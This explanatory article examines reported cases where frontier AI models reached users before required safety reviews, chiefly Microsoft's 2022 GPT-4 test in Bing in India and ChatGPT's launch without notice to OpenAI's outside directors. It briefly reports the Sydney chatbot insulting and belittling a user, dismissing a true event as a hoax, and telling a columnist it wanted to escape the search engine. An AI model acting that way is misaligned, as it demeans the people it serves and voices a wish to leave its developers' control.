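# Frontier AI models launched without a required internal safety review

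## What a required safety review is, and how a launch can miss it

A required safety review is an examination that an AI developer must complete before people outside the company can use a new model. The requirement may come from the developer's own rules, an agreement with a partner, or a law. Developers apply such reviews mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, because these may help a user make a weapon or break into a computer network. A launch here means the moment a model version first reaches anyone outside the developer, even in a limited test on a small share of users. A bypass is a launch that happens, intentionally or by mistake, before it has been approved in the required review.

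Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out their rules for assessing severe risks and deciding whether to release a model. These frameworks vary in how specific they are. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve policies with safeguards for models in use, but only nine with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which extra precautions begin. Without a threshold, it is harder for an outsider to show that a model needed a particular review.

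### The steps of a launch review

Companies arrange their reviews differently, but the steps tend to come in the same order. A team submits a particular version of a model and describes its intended use, which might be a public chatbot or a service for software developers. Testers then try the model out. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI's red team* (2023) that 50 academics and experts spent six months probing GPT-4 and trying to break it before OpenAI released it that year. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used the model to suggest a new nerve agent. Engineers call this adversarial testing red teaming, and they usually add measurements to it. Microsoft, for instance, scores "groundedness" by checking the claims in a model's answer against a source text. A claim missing from the source counts as ungrounded even if it is true.

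Reviewers have to judge from the test results whether the remaining danger is acceptable, given the safeguards and the intended use. Someone with authority then approves the launch, refuses it or sets conditions, which might restrict the number of users or the length of a conversation. When Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search chatbot that ran partly on GPT-4, it released the product in stages, filtered harmful output and capped the number of exchanges in a session. Microsoft presented these measures as its own ways of managing risk, but an approver could require the same measures as conditions of launch.

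Last, engineers open access to the model. This technical step is separate from the decision that should come before it. Unless the company has built a check to prevent it, an engineer can expose a model to the public by changing a server setting, even if the reviewers have not met. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes much the same sequence of evaluation, safeguards, a deployment decision, and then oversight and reporting.

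### The Deployment Safety Board

Several of the reported cases involve the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI that reviews frontier models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board in an update on its safety policies, which it prepared for that year's UK AI Safety Summit and issued on 26 October, according to Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*. Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021, well before any law or outside commitment required them.

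OpenAI and Microsoft jointly defined capability thresholds, and models that reach one must be reviewed "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft did not define "downstream deployment", but the phrase ordinarily means using a model inside another product or service. On that reading, Microsoft would need the review before putting a new OpenAI model into Bing, even if OpenAI had not released the model on its own website.

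For each review, staff prepare detailed documents that record how the companies identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate. The review also includes "capability discovery", or finding out what the model can do. Microsoft wrote that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, and that it expected the process to change over time. Microsoft also runs its own later review of how the model behaves inside a product. An OpenAI model intended for a Microsoft product therefore has to pass two reviews, and passing one doesn't show that it passed the other.

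The description leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check whether a launch followed the rule. Microsoft did not name the board's members or describe how they vote. It did not say how many seats each company holds, what happens when the two sides disagree, or whether either chief executive can overrule the result. The description also omits the thresholds, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether an upgrade to an existing model needed a new review.

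Most importantly, Microsoft did not say whether the DSB can stop a launch. Corporate boards of this kind differ on that point. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* contrasts Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, with Microsoft's AETHER committee, which advises the company's leaders. Microsoft's phrase for the DSB, "comprehensive pre-release review process", could describe either model. If the DSB only advises, a launch against its advice might break no rule, but a launch before it had met would still break the rule that a review comes first.

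### Five situations

People who report that a company skipped a safety review may mean any of five different things.

The plainest way to miss a required review is to release a model version to outside users when no reviewer has examined it. A company accused of this may reply that the version did not need a review, because it fell below the threshold or because somebody had granted an exemption. In one case of a claimed exemption, Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath that Altman, the chief executive, had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. She also testified that she did not think he was telling the truth. Whether the model was then released without review, and whether the lawyers had any power to waive the review, are separate questions.

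In other cases the review takes place, but only after people outside the company have begun to use the model. In a letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, cite reports that Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 before the safety board (DSB) had approved it. Later approval does not undo the lapse, because users were exposed for a time to a risk that nobody with authority had accepted. It does make the lapse harder to see, since Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the DSB's process would be accurate whether the board acted before or after outside users first used the model.

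A review can also be done on time but not cover what the company launches. Developers keep adjusting a model after testing, and they attach new tools to it. White, for example, used plug-ins to give GPT-4 new sources of information, including scientific papers. Reviewers who had approved GPT-4 as a plain chatbot would have learned little about GPT-4 with those plug-ins. Approval for a few hundred testers has the same problem if the company then opens the model to everyone. It is hard to decide how large a change must be to require a new review. If the rules don't specify this, critics may have found a gap in the rules rather than a breach.

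Falsely telling overseers that a review has taken place is a different failing from skipping the review. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's board that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. The director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If this account is right, the board heard something false, but OpenAI bypassed the review only if it released the other two enhancements before the committee had finished reviewing them.

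Finally, a company may carry out its review properly but not publish the results. This may break a public promise or a legal duty under California's frontier AI law, but it is not a bypass, because reviewers approved the launch beforehand. Outsiders cannot tell an unpublished review from a missing one, and much of the public argument comes from people who see no report and infer that there was no review.

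In the strict sense, a bypass is a launch that had no review, came before its review, or involved a version or use the reviewers had not approved. False reports to overseers and missing publications need separate proof and have separate remedies.

### Approval, notice and the records of each

A duty to obtain approval also differs from a duty to inform a board. OpenAI's rules include both. Under the plan it published in December 2023, a Safety Advisory Group was to review all safety reports and send them to the executives and the board at the same time, as ETV Bharat reported. The executives would decide and the board could reverse their decisions, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). A launch under this plan did not need the directors' consent, but the directors did need to receive the reports, because they could not reverse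 a decision they had not heard about.

OpenAI later gave more power to one committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2024) reported in September of that year that the committee, which until then could only make recommendations, would be able to supervise the evaluation of new models and delay launches over safety concerns. This is stronger than a right to information, but it is not a rule that every launch must wait for the committee's approval. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the advisory group makes recommendations to leadership while the committee "performs oversight of major model releases".

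An agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general has since also given the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, a right to the information that the for-profit company's board receives about safety decisions. It lets him observe all of the board's meetings, though he has no seat on the board (Fortune, 2025).

The same distinction between notice and approval applies to the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley testified that they had no advance notice, according to court filings reported by GeekWire. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication to the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* (2026). This testimony concerns notice and does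 not establish that OpenAI needed an approval for ChatGPT and lacked it.

Different records would settle the two kinds of dispute. An investigator could see whether a model went out too early by comparing the approval record with the exposure log. The approval record is the dated document showing who approved which model version, for which use and on what conditions. The exposure log is the technical record of which model version served which users, and from what moment. For a complaint like McCauley's, the investigator should ask for the notice record, which consists of the minutes, papers or messages that show what an overseer learned and when.

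Companies do not normally publish any of these, but many publish a system card or model card, which reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The *GPT-4 System Card* discusses the model's limitations and risky abilities and gives a high-level overview of the safety work before deployment. Such an overview can be accurate without being a dated decision about one version of the model. The artefacts that staff prepare for the DSB are no substitute for an approval either, because they are inputs to a review that may or may not lead to one.

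### How strong the evidence is

Because the internal records are mostly unavailable, accounts of the cases rest on evidence of very uneven quality. A company's own admission usually deserves the most weight, because a company has little to gain from a false one. Denials deserve much less. Warren and Trahan write that Microsoft first denied that the test in India had happened, then reversed itself. Even an admission is evidence only of what it states, so a company that admits a test took place has not admitted that its rules forbade the test.

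The next kind of evidence is documents from the time of the events, such as emails, messages, minutes and logs. Fading memory and hindsight don't affect them, but somebody has usually chosen which ones the public sees. GeekWire read more than 200 documents, many of them newly public exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded and now competes with through his own company. The outlet cautions that the latest batch is a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. If an email is missing from such a collection, that is weak evidence that it never existed, unless someone has searched the whole mailbox.

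Sworn testimony ranks a little lower. Witnesses risk prosecution if they lie, and opposing lawyers can question them, but they are often recalling conversations from years before and may have interests of their own. Murati now runs another AI company. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. These ties are a reason to look for corroboration, but not to dismiss the testimony. Murati's evidence is also mixed, since she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay on as chief executive in 2023.

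Named witnesses who speak outside court come next. In 2024, Toner publicly accused Altman of lying to other directors and said that the four who dismissed him could no longer believe what he told them. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2024). Readers at least knew who she was and what position she had held, and could take her quarrel with Altman into account. Her later deposition about the ChatGPT launch carries more weight because she gave it under oath.

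Unnamed sources are the weakest evidence. A reporter may have checked an anonymous account with several people, but readers cannot tell how close the source was to the events or what the source wanted. Hagey's account of the three GPT-4 enhancements draws on insiders, and outsiders cannot check it directly without the committee's approval record. An account does not become more reliable when others repeat it. The letter from Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress, relies on earlier reports for its account of the test in India, so that account can be no more reliable than those reports.

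## Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in Bing in India, 2022

In the earliest reported case, insiders say that in 2022 Microsoft let some Bing users in India try GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released and the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had not approved. A version of this story became public in June 2024. Microsoft denied it and then withdrew the denial, which makes the test one of the better supported cases. Many details are still missing, and complaints about a Bing chatbot called Sydney are not a reliable source for them because they may have had nothing to do with GPT-4.

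### Sydney and the new Bing

Microsoft was testing chatbots in Bing well before it had GPT-4. Its spokesperson Caitlin Roulston said in February 2023 that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which the company had begun testing in India in late 2020. Microsoft has written that OpenAI shared its next-generation model in the summer of 2022, inspiring the company to look for ways to build it into Bing. Any test of GPT-4 on Indian users must therefore have happened after that.

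On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, posted a complaint about the chatbot Sydney on Microsoft's support forum. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) recounts the exchange as Gupta reported it. The chatbot turned rude when Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. Gupta warned that Microsoft might hear about this, and the chatbot replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed. You are wasting your time and energy." When Gupta suggested sharing screenshots, the chatbot called this a "futile and desperate attempt".

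The chatbot also dismissed Elon Musk's recent purchase of Twitter as a hoax when Gupta cited one of Musk's own tweets about it, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. A second user posted similar examples in the thread and claimed to have had access from the second week of December to the first week of January.

These reports do not seem to have reached the people in charge of the product. Semafor reported in February 2023 that the support agent on the forum had to ask whether the complaint was about Bing. That month Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some complaints.

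Parakhin was responding to a row over the new Bing. Microsoft had presented it on 7 February 2023, at an event where Altman also discussed the product, as Mollman (2023) wrote in an earlier article, and had opened it to a limited set of users. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, then spent two hours talking to the chatbot. It told him its real name was Sydney, it wanted to escape the search engine and it loved him. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported that Microsoft soon limited conversations to five turns. Jordi Ribas, a vice-president for search, explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. During the row Ben Schmidt, who works on information design at Nomic, found Gupta's old post and drew attention to it. He thought Microsoft had tested Sydney in both India and Indonesia.

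*Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) reports that Microsoft confirmed which model the new Bing used on 15 March, just after OpenAI announced GPT-4. Microsoft wrote that anyone who had tried the Bing preview in the previous five weeks had already used an early version of GPT-4. Five weeks before that was 8 February, the day after the launch event, so members of the public had been using the model for more than a month before OpenAI announced it. An announcement date is therefore a poor guide to when a model first reached outside users, and the India test would put that date even earlier for GPT-4.

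### Whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4

The rude chatbot of November 2022 may have been GPT-4, though the evidence is circumstantial. Microsoft had received the model a few months earlier, and Gupta was writing from India, where insiders say Microsoft tested it. Mollman also noted that the replies resemble those Roose and others got the following February, when Bing was running on an early version of GPT-4.

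But the resemblance is weak evidence, because a chatbot's manner depends partly on its makers' instructions and its training examples. Microsoft could have carried these over from one model to the next, as it seems to have done with the name Sydney, making two quite different models sound alike. It is also uncertain how accurately Gupta reported the replies. Mollman could not confirm that they were authentic. The AI researcher Gary Marcus first suspected a hoax and later decided that the exchange was real, but he had no access to Microsoft's records either.

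The mistake about Twitter doesn't help to identify the model, because an old model and an early GPT-4 could both have made it. A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date and has no information about later events unless a user or a search engine supplies it. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in late October 2022, less than a month before Gupta's post.

Roulston's statement suggests, but does not establish, that the test used an older model. She said that the feature Microsoft began testing in 2020 was based on earlier models, but engineers could have put a newer model behind the same feature two years later. She was also speaking about three weeks before Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing ran on GPT-4, so she may have had a commercial reason to be vague about the models involved.

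Microsoft's two accounts of Sydney's history don't quite match. Parakhin's "year" would mean the test began in about February 2022, while Roulston put the start in late 2020. Both could be right if Sydney began in India and reached other markets later. On either account, Sydney was running before OpenAI shared its new model, so it must have used a different model at first. By November 2022, Microsoft could have moved all of Sydney's users to GPT-4, a small fraction of them, or none.

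Gupta's post is good evidence that people outside Microsoft were using a Bing chatbot that November and that at least one of them complained about it. The post does not prove that GPT-4 was in public use then, because it is unclear which model the chatbot used. That claim depends on other evidence, which came out more than a year later.

### The allegation and Microsoft's two answers

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns about the risks of their employers' work. One of the organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, spoke to the New York Times. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, his only specific complaint in the article was that some employees thought Microsoft had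 put "a new version of GPT-4" into Bing without testing it properly. Microsoft denied this.

In June 2024 the evidence was thin. Kokotajlo had put his name to the complaint, but he was passing on what unnamed colleagues believed. Platformer thought that readers hoping for startling allegations would be disappointed, but noted that the letter itself offered a possible explanation, since employees had signed agreements that forbade them to say more. OpenAI has said that it is removing some of the more onerous terms. A careful reader at the time could reasonably have believed neither the second-hand complaint nor the flat denial.

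Microsoft then changed its answer, as Warren and Trahan record in their letter to Altman. This reversal is the best evidence that a test took place.

The Wall Street Journal is the main source for the claim that the DSB had not approved the test. According to Windows Central's summary of the newspaper's report, Microsoft released a test of the unreleased GPT-4 in India without proper approval from the joint safety board, and this was seen as a major breach of confidence. Keach Hagey, a reporter at the Journal, also describes the test in her book. The book and the newspaper report probably draw on the same insiders, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

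Kokotajlo's complaint of a release without proper testing also differs from the insiders' later accounts, which describe a release without the board's approval. A team can test a model for months and still launch it before the board has met. If a Microsoft spokesperson had asked the Bing team whether it had released GPT-4 without proper testing, the team could have sincerely said no.

The phrase "a new version of GPT-4" could have caused a second misunderstanding. GPT-4 was not officially released until March 2023, so someone at Microsoft might have taken the phrase to mean a later update and searched the wrong year. It is unknown whether this happened, and Microsoft may simply have given a false answer. But the company had already made a similar mistake about the same product when Parakhin announced that nobody had complained about Sydney. Complaints had by then been on Microsoft's own forum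 for almost three months.

### What OpenAI's directors heard

According to the insiders' account in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety committee's approval. The summary lists this among the reasons they came to distrust him before dismissing him in November 2023. If the account is right, the directors must have learned of the test from someone else.

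How serious the omission was depends on what Altman knew and when. If he knew of the test beforehand, he allowed a partner to bypass a board his company had helped set up. If he found out afterwards, he had done nothing wrong until then, but he should have reported the lapse and, on this account, did not. Microsoft's engineers may also have told nobody at OpenAI, in which case Altman was for a time as unaware of the test as the directors were. The phrase "failed to tell" suggests that he knew at some point, but not when.

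Word of the test did spread inside OpenAI at some point, since Kokotajlo's colleagues had heard enough to believe that something had gone wrong. But the directors did not run the company day to day and depended on its chief executive for such news. McCauley, a director, said in a deposition played to the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as Piedmont Exedra reported in May 2026. She was describing Altman's conduct in general. Her testimony helps explain why the directors would have taken his silence about the India test badly, but it doesn't establish that he knew about it.

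In reply to the open letter, an OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company was proud of its "track record providing the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and welcomed rigorous debate. The statement, as Platformer quotes it, does not mention Bing or what Altman told the board.

Records of who was told about the test, and when, could answer part of this question. An investigator would look for the first message to Altman about the test, then check the minutes and papers of each later board meeting to see whether he told the directors. If that first message came from the directors, the complaint against him would be largely unfounded.

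### Whether the test broke a rule, and how much it mattered

The rule published in Microsoft (2023) calls for a DSB review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". Putting GPT-4 into Bing counts as downstream deployment. The test in India would also have been the first time the model reached people outside the two companies and their invited testers.

Microsoft might argue that a limited experiment is not a release or a deployment. This would be hard to sustain, because a company could then run one experiment after another on more and more users without ever needing approval. Microsoft might instead argue that the early version fell below the threshold. That is possible, since the thresholds are not public, but Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed, so the model must have needed a review at some stage.

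A better defence would be that the rule may have been looser in 2022. Microsoft says it set up the board's processes in 2021, but it published this wording in October 2023, about a year after the test. However, the people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal evidently thought the test had needed approval, since they mentioned that it had none.

It is hard to say how dangerous the model was. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned. If those were the six months before the announcement, the work began around the middle of September 2022, and a version that Indian users tried in November would have had less than half of it. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content. That figure is for the model announced in March, so it does not show that an early version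 from the previous year was safe.

No serious harm from the test is known. If Gupta was talking to GPT-4, the known harm is limited to some insults and a false claim about Twitter.

A reasonable argument for small live tests is that ordinary users do things testers don't think of, and it is better for a few thousand people to find a fault than for a hundred million. When Roose asked about his conversation with the chatbot, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft knew the risk of releasing a chatbot without such caution, because in 2016 it had released its chatbot Tay on Twitter and had to withdraw it in less than 24 hours, after it began posting racist messages.

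This argument doesn't fit the Bing case well, because Gupta had already found the fault. She told Microsoft in November that its chatbot became hostile, yet in February the company launched the new Bing without the limit on conversations that it soon had to impose. A live test makes a product safer only if somebody reads the results. Requiring approval would not have ruled out a test, since the DSB could have allowed one on condition that Microsoft kept it small and had someone watch the complaints.

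The precedent is the stronger reason to care about the lapse. If engineers may skip the board whenever they think a model is harmless, the board will review only models that someone already suspects, even though it exists partly to find dangers that nobody has suspected. Launching before review may do little damage with a chatbot that insults people, but it would be much worse with a model that could help someone break into a power company's network. A company is unlikely to become stricter about review as its products become more valuable.

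Testimony about OpenAI's later years gives some support to this worry about commercial pressure. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at the company, testified for Musk's side on 7 May 2026. She told the jury that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research towards commercial products while she was there. She also said she learned at the end of 2024 that her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI, would be dissolved. She left soon afterwards.

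Campbell also testified that Musk's own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. She said she had supported Altman's return in 2023 because she thought it was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. These parts of her testimony concern OpenAI's shifting priorities and don't show what Microsoft's engineers did in 2022.

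### How a small test can escape review

The test could have bypassed the review without anyone planning it. Search companies constantly try out changes on a small share of their users. Engineers load the new version onto servers alongside the old one, write a rule that sends, say, one user in a hundred to it, and compare how the two groups behave. In a market with a million daily users, that would be 10,000 people. Most such experiments change something trivial, like the order of results or the size of a heading, so a team can usually start one without asking anyone outside its department. Engineers can use the same kind of rule to switch users to a new model behind a chatbot. Unless someone has programmed the system to require the DSB's approval, a team can launch an unreviewed frontier model as easily as it can change a heading.

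The DSB, a joint board, was responsible for deciding whether GPT-4 was ready, but Microsoft alone ran Bing and decided what its users saw. Microsoft's description of the DSB mentions no means of monitoring live traffic. The board and OpenAI would have depended on the Bing team to tell them about the test.

Microsoft may not have needed OpenAI's help to run the model. Lokmat Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that a few teams inside Microsoft had access to the code and weights of OpenAI's models, although most did not. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. It isn't clear whether Bing's engineers belonged to one of these teams. If they did, they could have served GPT-4 to users in India without sending any requests to OpenAI. In any case, OpenAI was developing its models on Microsoft's own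 cloud computers.

OpenAI did know about the public launch in advance. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarises another Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a Bing chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft launched it anyway. These warnings concern the February 2023 launch, so they are not evidence about the test in India. But they suggest that once Microsoft had the model, OpenAI could object to how Microsoft used it but could not easily stop it.

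Divided control also makes it easy for each side to assume that the other has done the checking. A Bing engineer might have assumed that a model sent by OpenAI was ready for use, while OpenAI staff might have assumed that Microsoft would come to the DSB before showing the model to anyone outside. Both assumptions would have been reasonable, and together they would have allowed the model to reach users without the board's review. No public account establishes that this happened, and outsiders would have much the same evidence if someone had deliberately skipped the board.

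### The log and the approval date

Bing's exposure log could settle most of these questions. For each conversation, it should record the time, the country and an identifier for the model that produced the answers. An early version of GPT-4 probably ran under a code name or version number, so anyone who searched the log for "GPT-4" might find nothing and conclude in good faith that there had been no test. An investigator would first need a list from OpenAI or Microsoft that matches each identifier to a model.

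With that list, the investigator could find when any version of GPT-4 first answered a user in India, and check Indonesia and the other markets too. The same search would show which model Gupta was using before the 23 November post.

Checking the insiders' claim also requires the DSB's approval record for GPT-4. Microsoft has not published its date, the version it covers or its conditions. The insiders are right that the test bypassed the board if the board had not approved the tested version for outside users by the time of the first conversation in the log, and wrong if it had.

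On the first day of the test, anyone with both records could have compared the two dates in a few minutes, without an inquiry. Microsoft had the log and also had seats on the board that would have issued the approval.

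## ChatGPT's launch and the board that was not told, 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a week after Gupta complained about Sydney on Microsoft's forum. Three people who were directors at the time have since testified that the board had no warning. Their testimony is good evidence that OpenAI failed to notify the board, but much weaker evidence that it bypassed a required safety review. That depends on which rules OpenAI had in 2022 and whether any of them covered a chatbot built on an existing model.

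### A low-key research preview

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, an early product that a company releases partly to learn how people use it. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained further for conversation. According to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*, OpenAI announced ChatGPT simply as a model that "interacts in a conversational way", and it became a massive hit over the following days and weeks.

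Few people inside the company seem to have expected this. The Atlantic reported that many employees who were not directly involved, including people in safety roles, did not realise the launch had happened. According to one employee, some who did know had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

The directors' reported testimony does not establish when executives decided to launch ChatGPT. If they chose 30 November only a week or two beforehand, there may have been no board meeting before the launch, though they could still have emailed the directors. If they had been planning the launch for months, it is harder to explain why they did not tell the board.

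### What the directors said

Toner made her complaint public on the podcast The TED AI Show on 28 May 2024, saying that OpenAI had not informed the board in advance and that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as adding that Altman could always produce an innocuous-sounding explanation when something worried the board. He could easily have described ChatGPT as a preview of existing technology, too minor to mention.

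Toner repeated her account under oath. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) reports that Toner and McCauley gave depositions in 2025, and jurors in Musk's lawsuit watched video of their testimony in May 2026. Toner said she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. This did not surprise her, because she was used to the board "not being very informed about things". She had come to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company.

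Reports of her words differ slightly. Local News Matters (2026) leaves out the "very", while the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) has an ellipsis where the word would be. The difference is small, but saying the board was not very informed implies that it had heard something.

A more serious discrepancy is that Local News Matters connects Toner's complaint with the release of "ChatGPT-4", though no product had that name. The same sentence mentions Microsoft's release of a version without the DSB's approval. The reporter may have combined two complaints, one about ChatGPT and one about the GPT-4 test in India. The other accounts of Toner's deposition refer to ChatGPT, as does her podcast interview.

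Zilis was probably describing a complaint the directors made after ChatGPT's release, which would be consistent with Toner's evidence. In a longer quotation given by Robertson and colleagues, Zilis said the directors were concerned about "that whole massive thing happening" without any communication to them, and hardly anyone would have called ChatGPT massive before it came out. Khaleej Times places the board's "extreme concern" earlier, when OpenAI was preparing the release. That timing would contradict Toner's evidence, because directors who objected beforehand must have known about the release.

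Lopatto, Peters and Field (2026), also writing for The Verge, report that Zilis said the "broad release" had not been discussed with the board, then add that "this was discussed in a board meeting". This most likely means that the directors discussed the lack of notice at a later meeting. If so, that meeting's minutes should record the complaint and perhaps Altman's answer.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy attacked Zilis's memory. When Zilis recalled messages she had not remembered in her deposition, Eddy told her that her "long-lost memories have since been recovered". *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) notes that Zilis had also been a party to the lawsuit before dropping her claims. These are reasons to be careful with her evidence, but Toner had given much the same account of the launch two years earlier.

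In describing McCauley's testimony, TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* mentions that Altman failed to tell the board about the launch, but it doesn't quote her on this point. The filings that GeekWire read are better evidence that she had no advance notice.

All three women refer to "the board", but Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were also directors, so at least some of the board must have known. The complaint is in effect that the executives on the board did not tell the outside directors. It is a fair complaint, because the outside directors were there to check the executives. Someone at OpenAI could still say "the board knew", which would be partly true but misleading.

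### The replies from OpenAI's side

Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board by the time of the podcast, told its makers that he and his colleagues were disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He did not confirm or dispute her account of the launch in that statement. Taylor joined the board after Altman's dismissal, so he had no first-hand knowledge of what directors heard in 2022.

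By then, the law firm WilmerHale had completed an outside review of Altman's dismissal for OpenAI. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the earlier board, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that the firm also faulted the directors for not letting Altman address their concerns before they acted.

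That criticism is partly justified here. Field and Lopatto (2026), also in The Verge, list the lack of disclosure about ChatGPT among the reasons for Altman's removal, but give more prominence to his interest in an OpenAI investment fund. They also report that neither Altman nor Brockman had been allowed to give his side. The directors dismissed Altman without asking whether he had a good explanation for his silence about ChatGPT.

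Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, named four witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, and asked Altman whether he agreed. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

Altman also told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that he doubted a lack of candour was the full reason for his firing and pointed out that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning.

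These accounts of Altman's testimony include no answer from him to the complaint about ChatGPT, nor do *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) and *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (Bloomberg, 2026). The full transcript or his own deposition may contain one.

Altman's general denial is compatible with Toner's account, because he could have left the directors uninformed without meaning to deceive them. He and Toner may also disagree about what counts as informing a board. If, for example, he told the directors that autumn that OpenAI planned to release more of its language models, he might have considered this enough notice of ChatGPT, while a director who then saw an unfamiliar chatbot on Twitter would not.

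The strongest argument for Altman is that OpenAI was releasing little that was new. Andrew Mayne, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that ChatGPT's base model had been available since March 2022 through the company's API, which lets outside programmers build OpenAI's models into their own software. An executive could reasonably have seen ChatGPT as a new interface to a model that outsiders had been using for eight months, and not as something to raise with the board. The low bets on its first week suggest that this view was sincere.

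The directors' complaint may also reflect hindsight. If ChatGPT had attracted only a few thousand hobbyists, the directors might never have asked why nobody told them about it.

But low expectations excuse only the silence before the launch. Once ChatGPT had become a hit, its importance was obvious, and an executive could have written to every director the same day. Toner said she learned of the launch from Twitter, but that doesn't show how soon OpenAI officially told the board. Altman's conduct would look like a misjudgement if the board got an explanation in the first week of December, and worse if the directors had to raise the matter themselves at a later meeting.

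OpenAI later won the trial, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) notes. Musk had sued for breach of charitable trust, so the win does not by itself show what directors knew in November 2022.

### Whether the board had a right to know

In the reported testimony, none of the three former directors cites a bylaw, resolution or written policy that required OpenAI to tell the board about a launch. Such a rule may exist in OpenAI's bylaws or the board's resolutions. OpenAI's plan for sending safety reports to the board came a year after ChatGPT's launch, so it did not cover that launch.

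Because there was no written rule, the complaint depends on the board's general duty. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and McCauley told the court that "our mandate was to be able to oversee the for-profit underneath us". She said the directors were not confident that the information they received allowed them to make informed decisions.

Musk's expert on nonprofits, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, described this duty to the jury in general terms. He said a nonprofit's board oversees the officers and makes sure they pursue its mission, but does not manage the organisation. One of its main tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. He considered it unacceptable for a chief executive to withhold complete and reliable information from the board, Piedmont Exedra reports.

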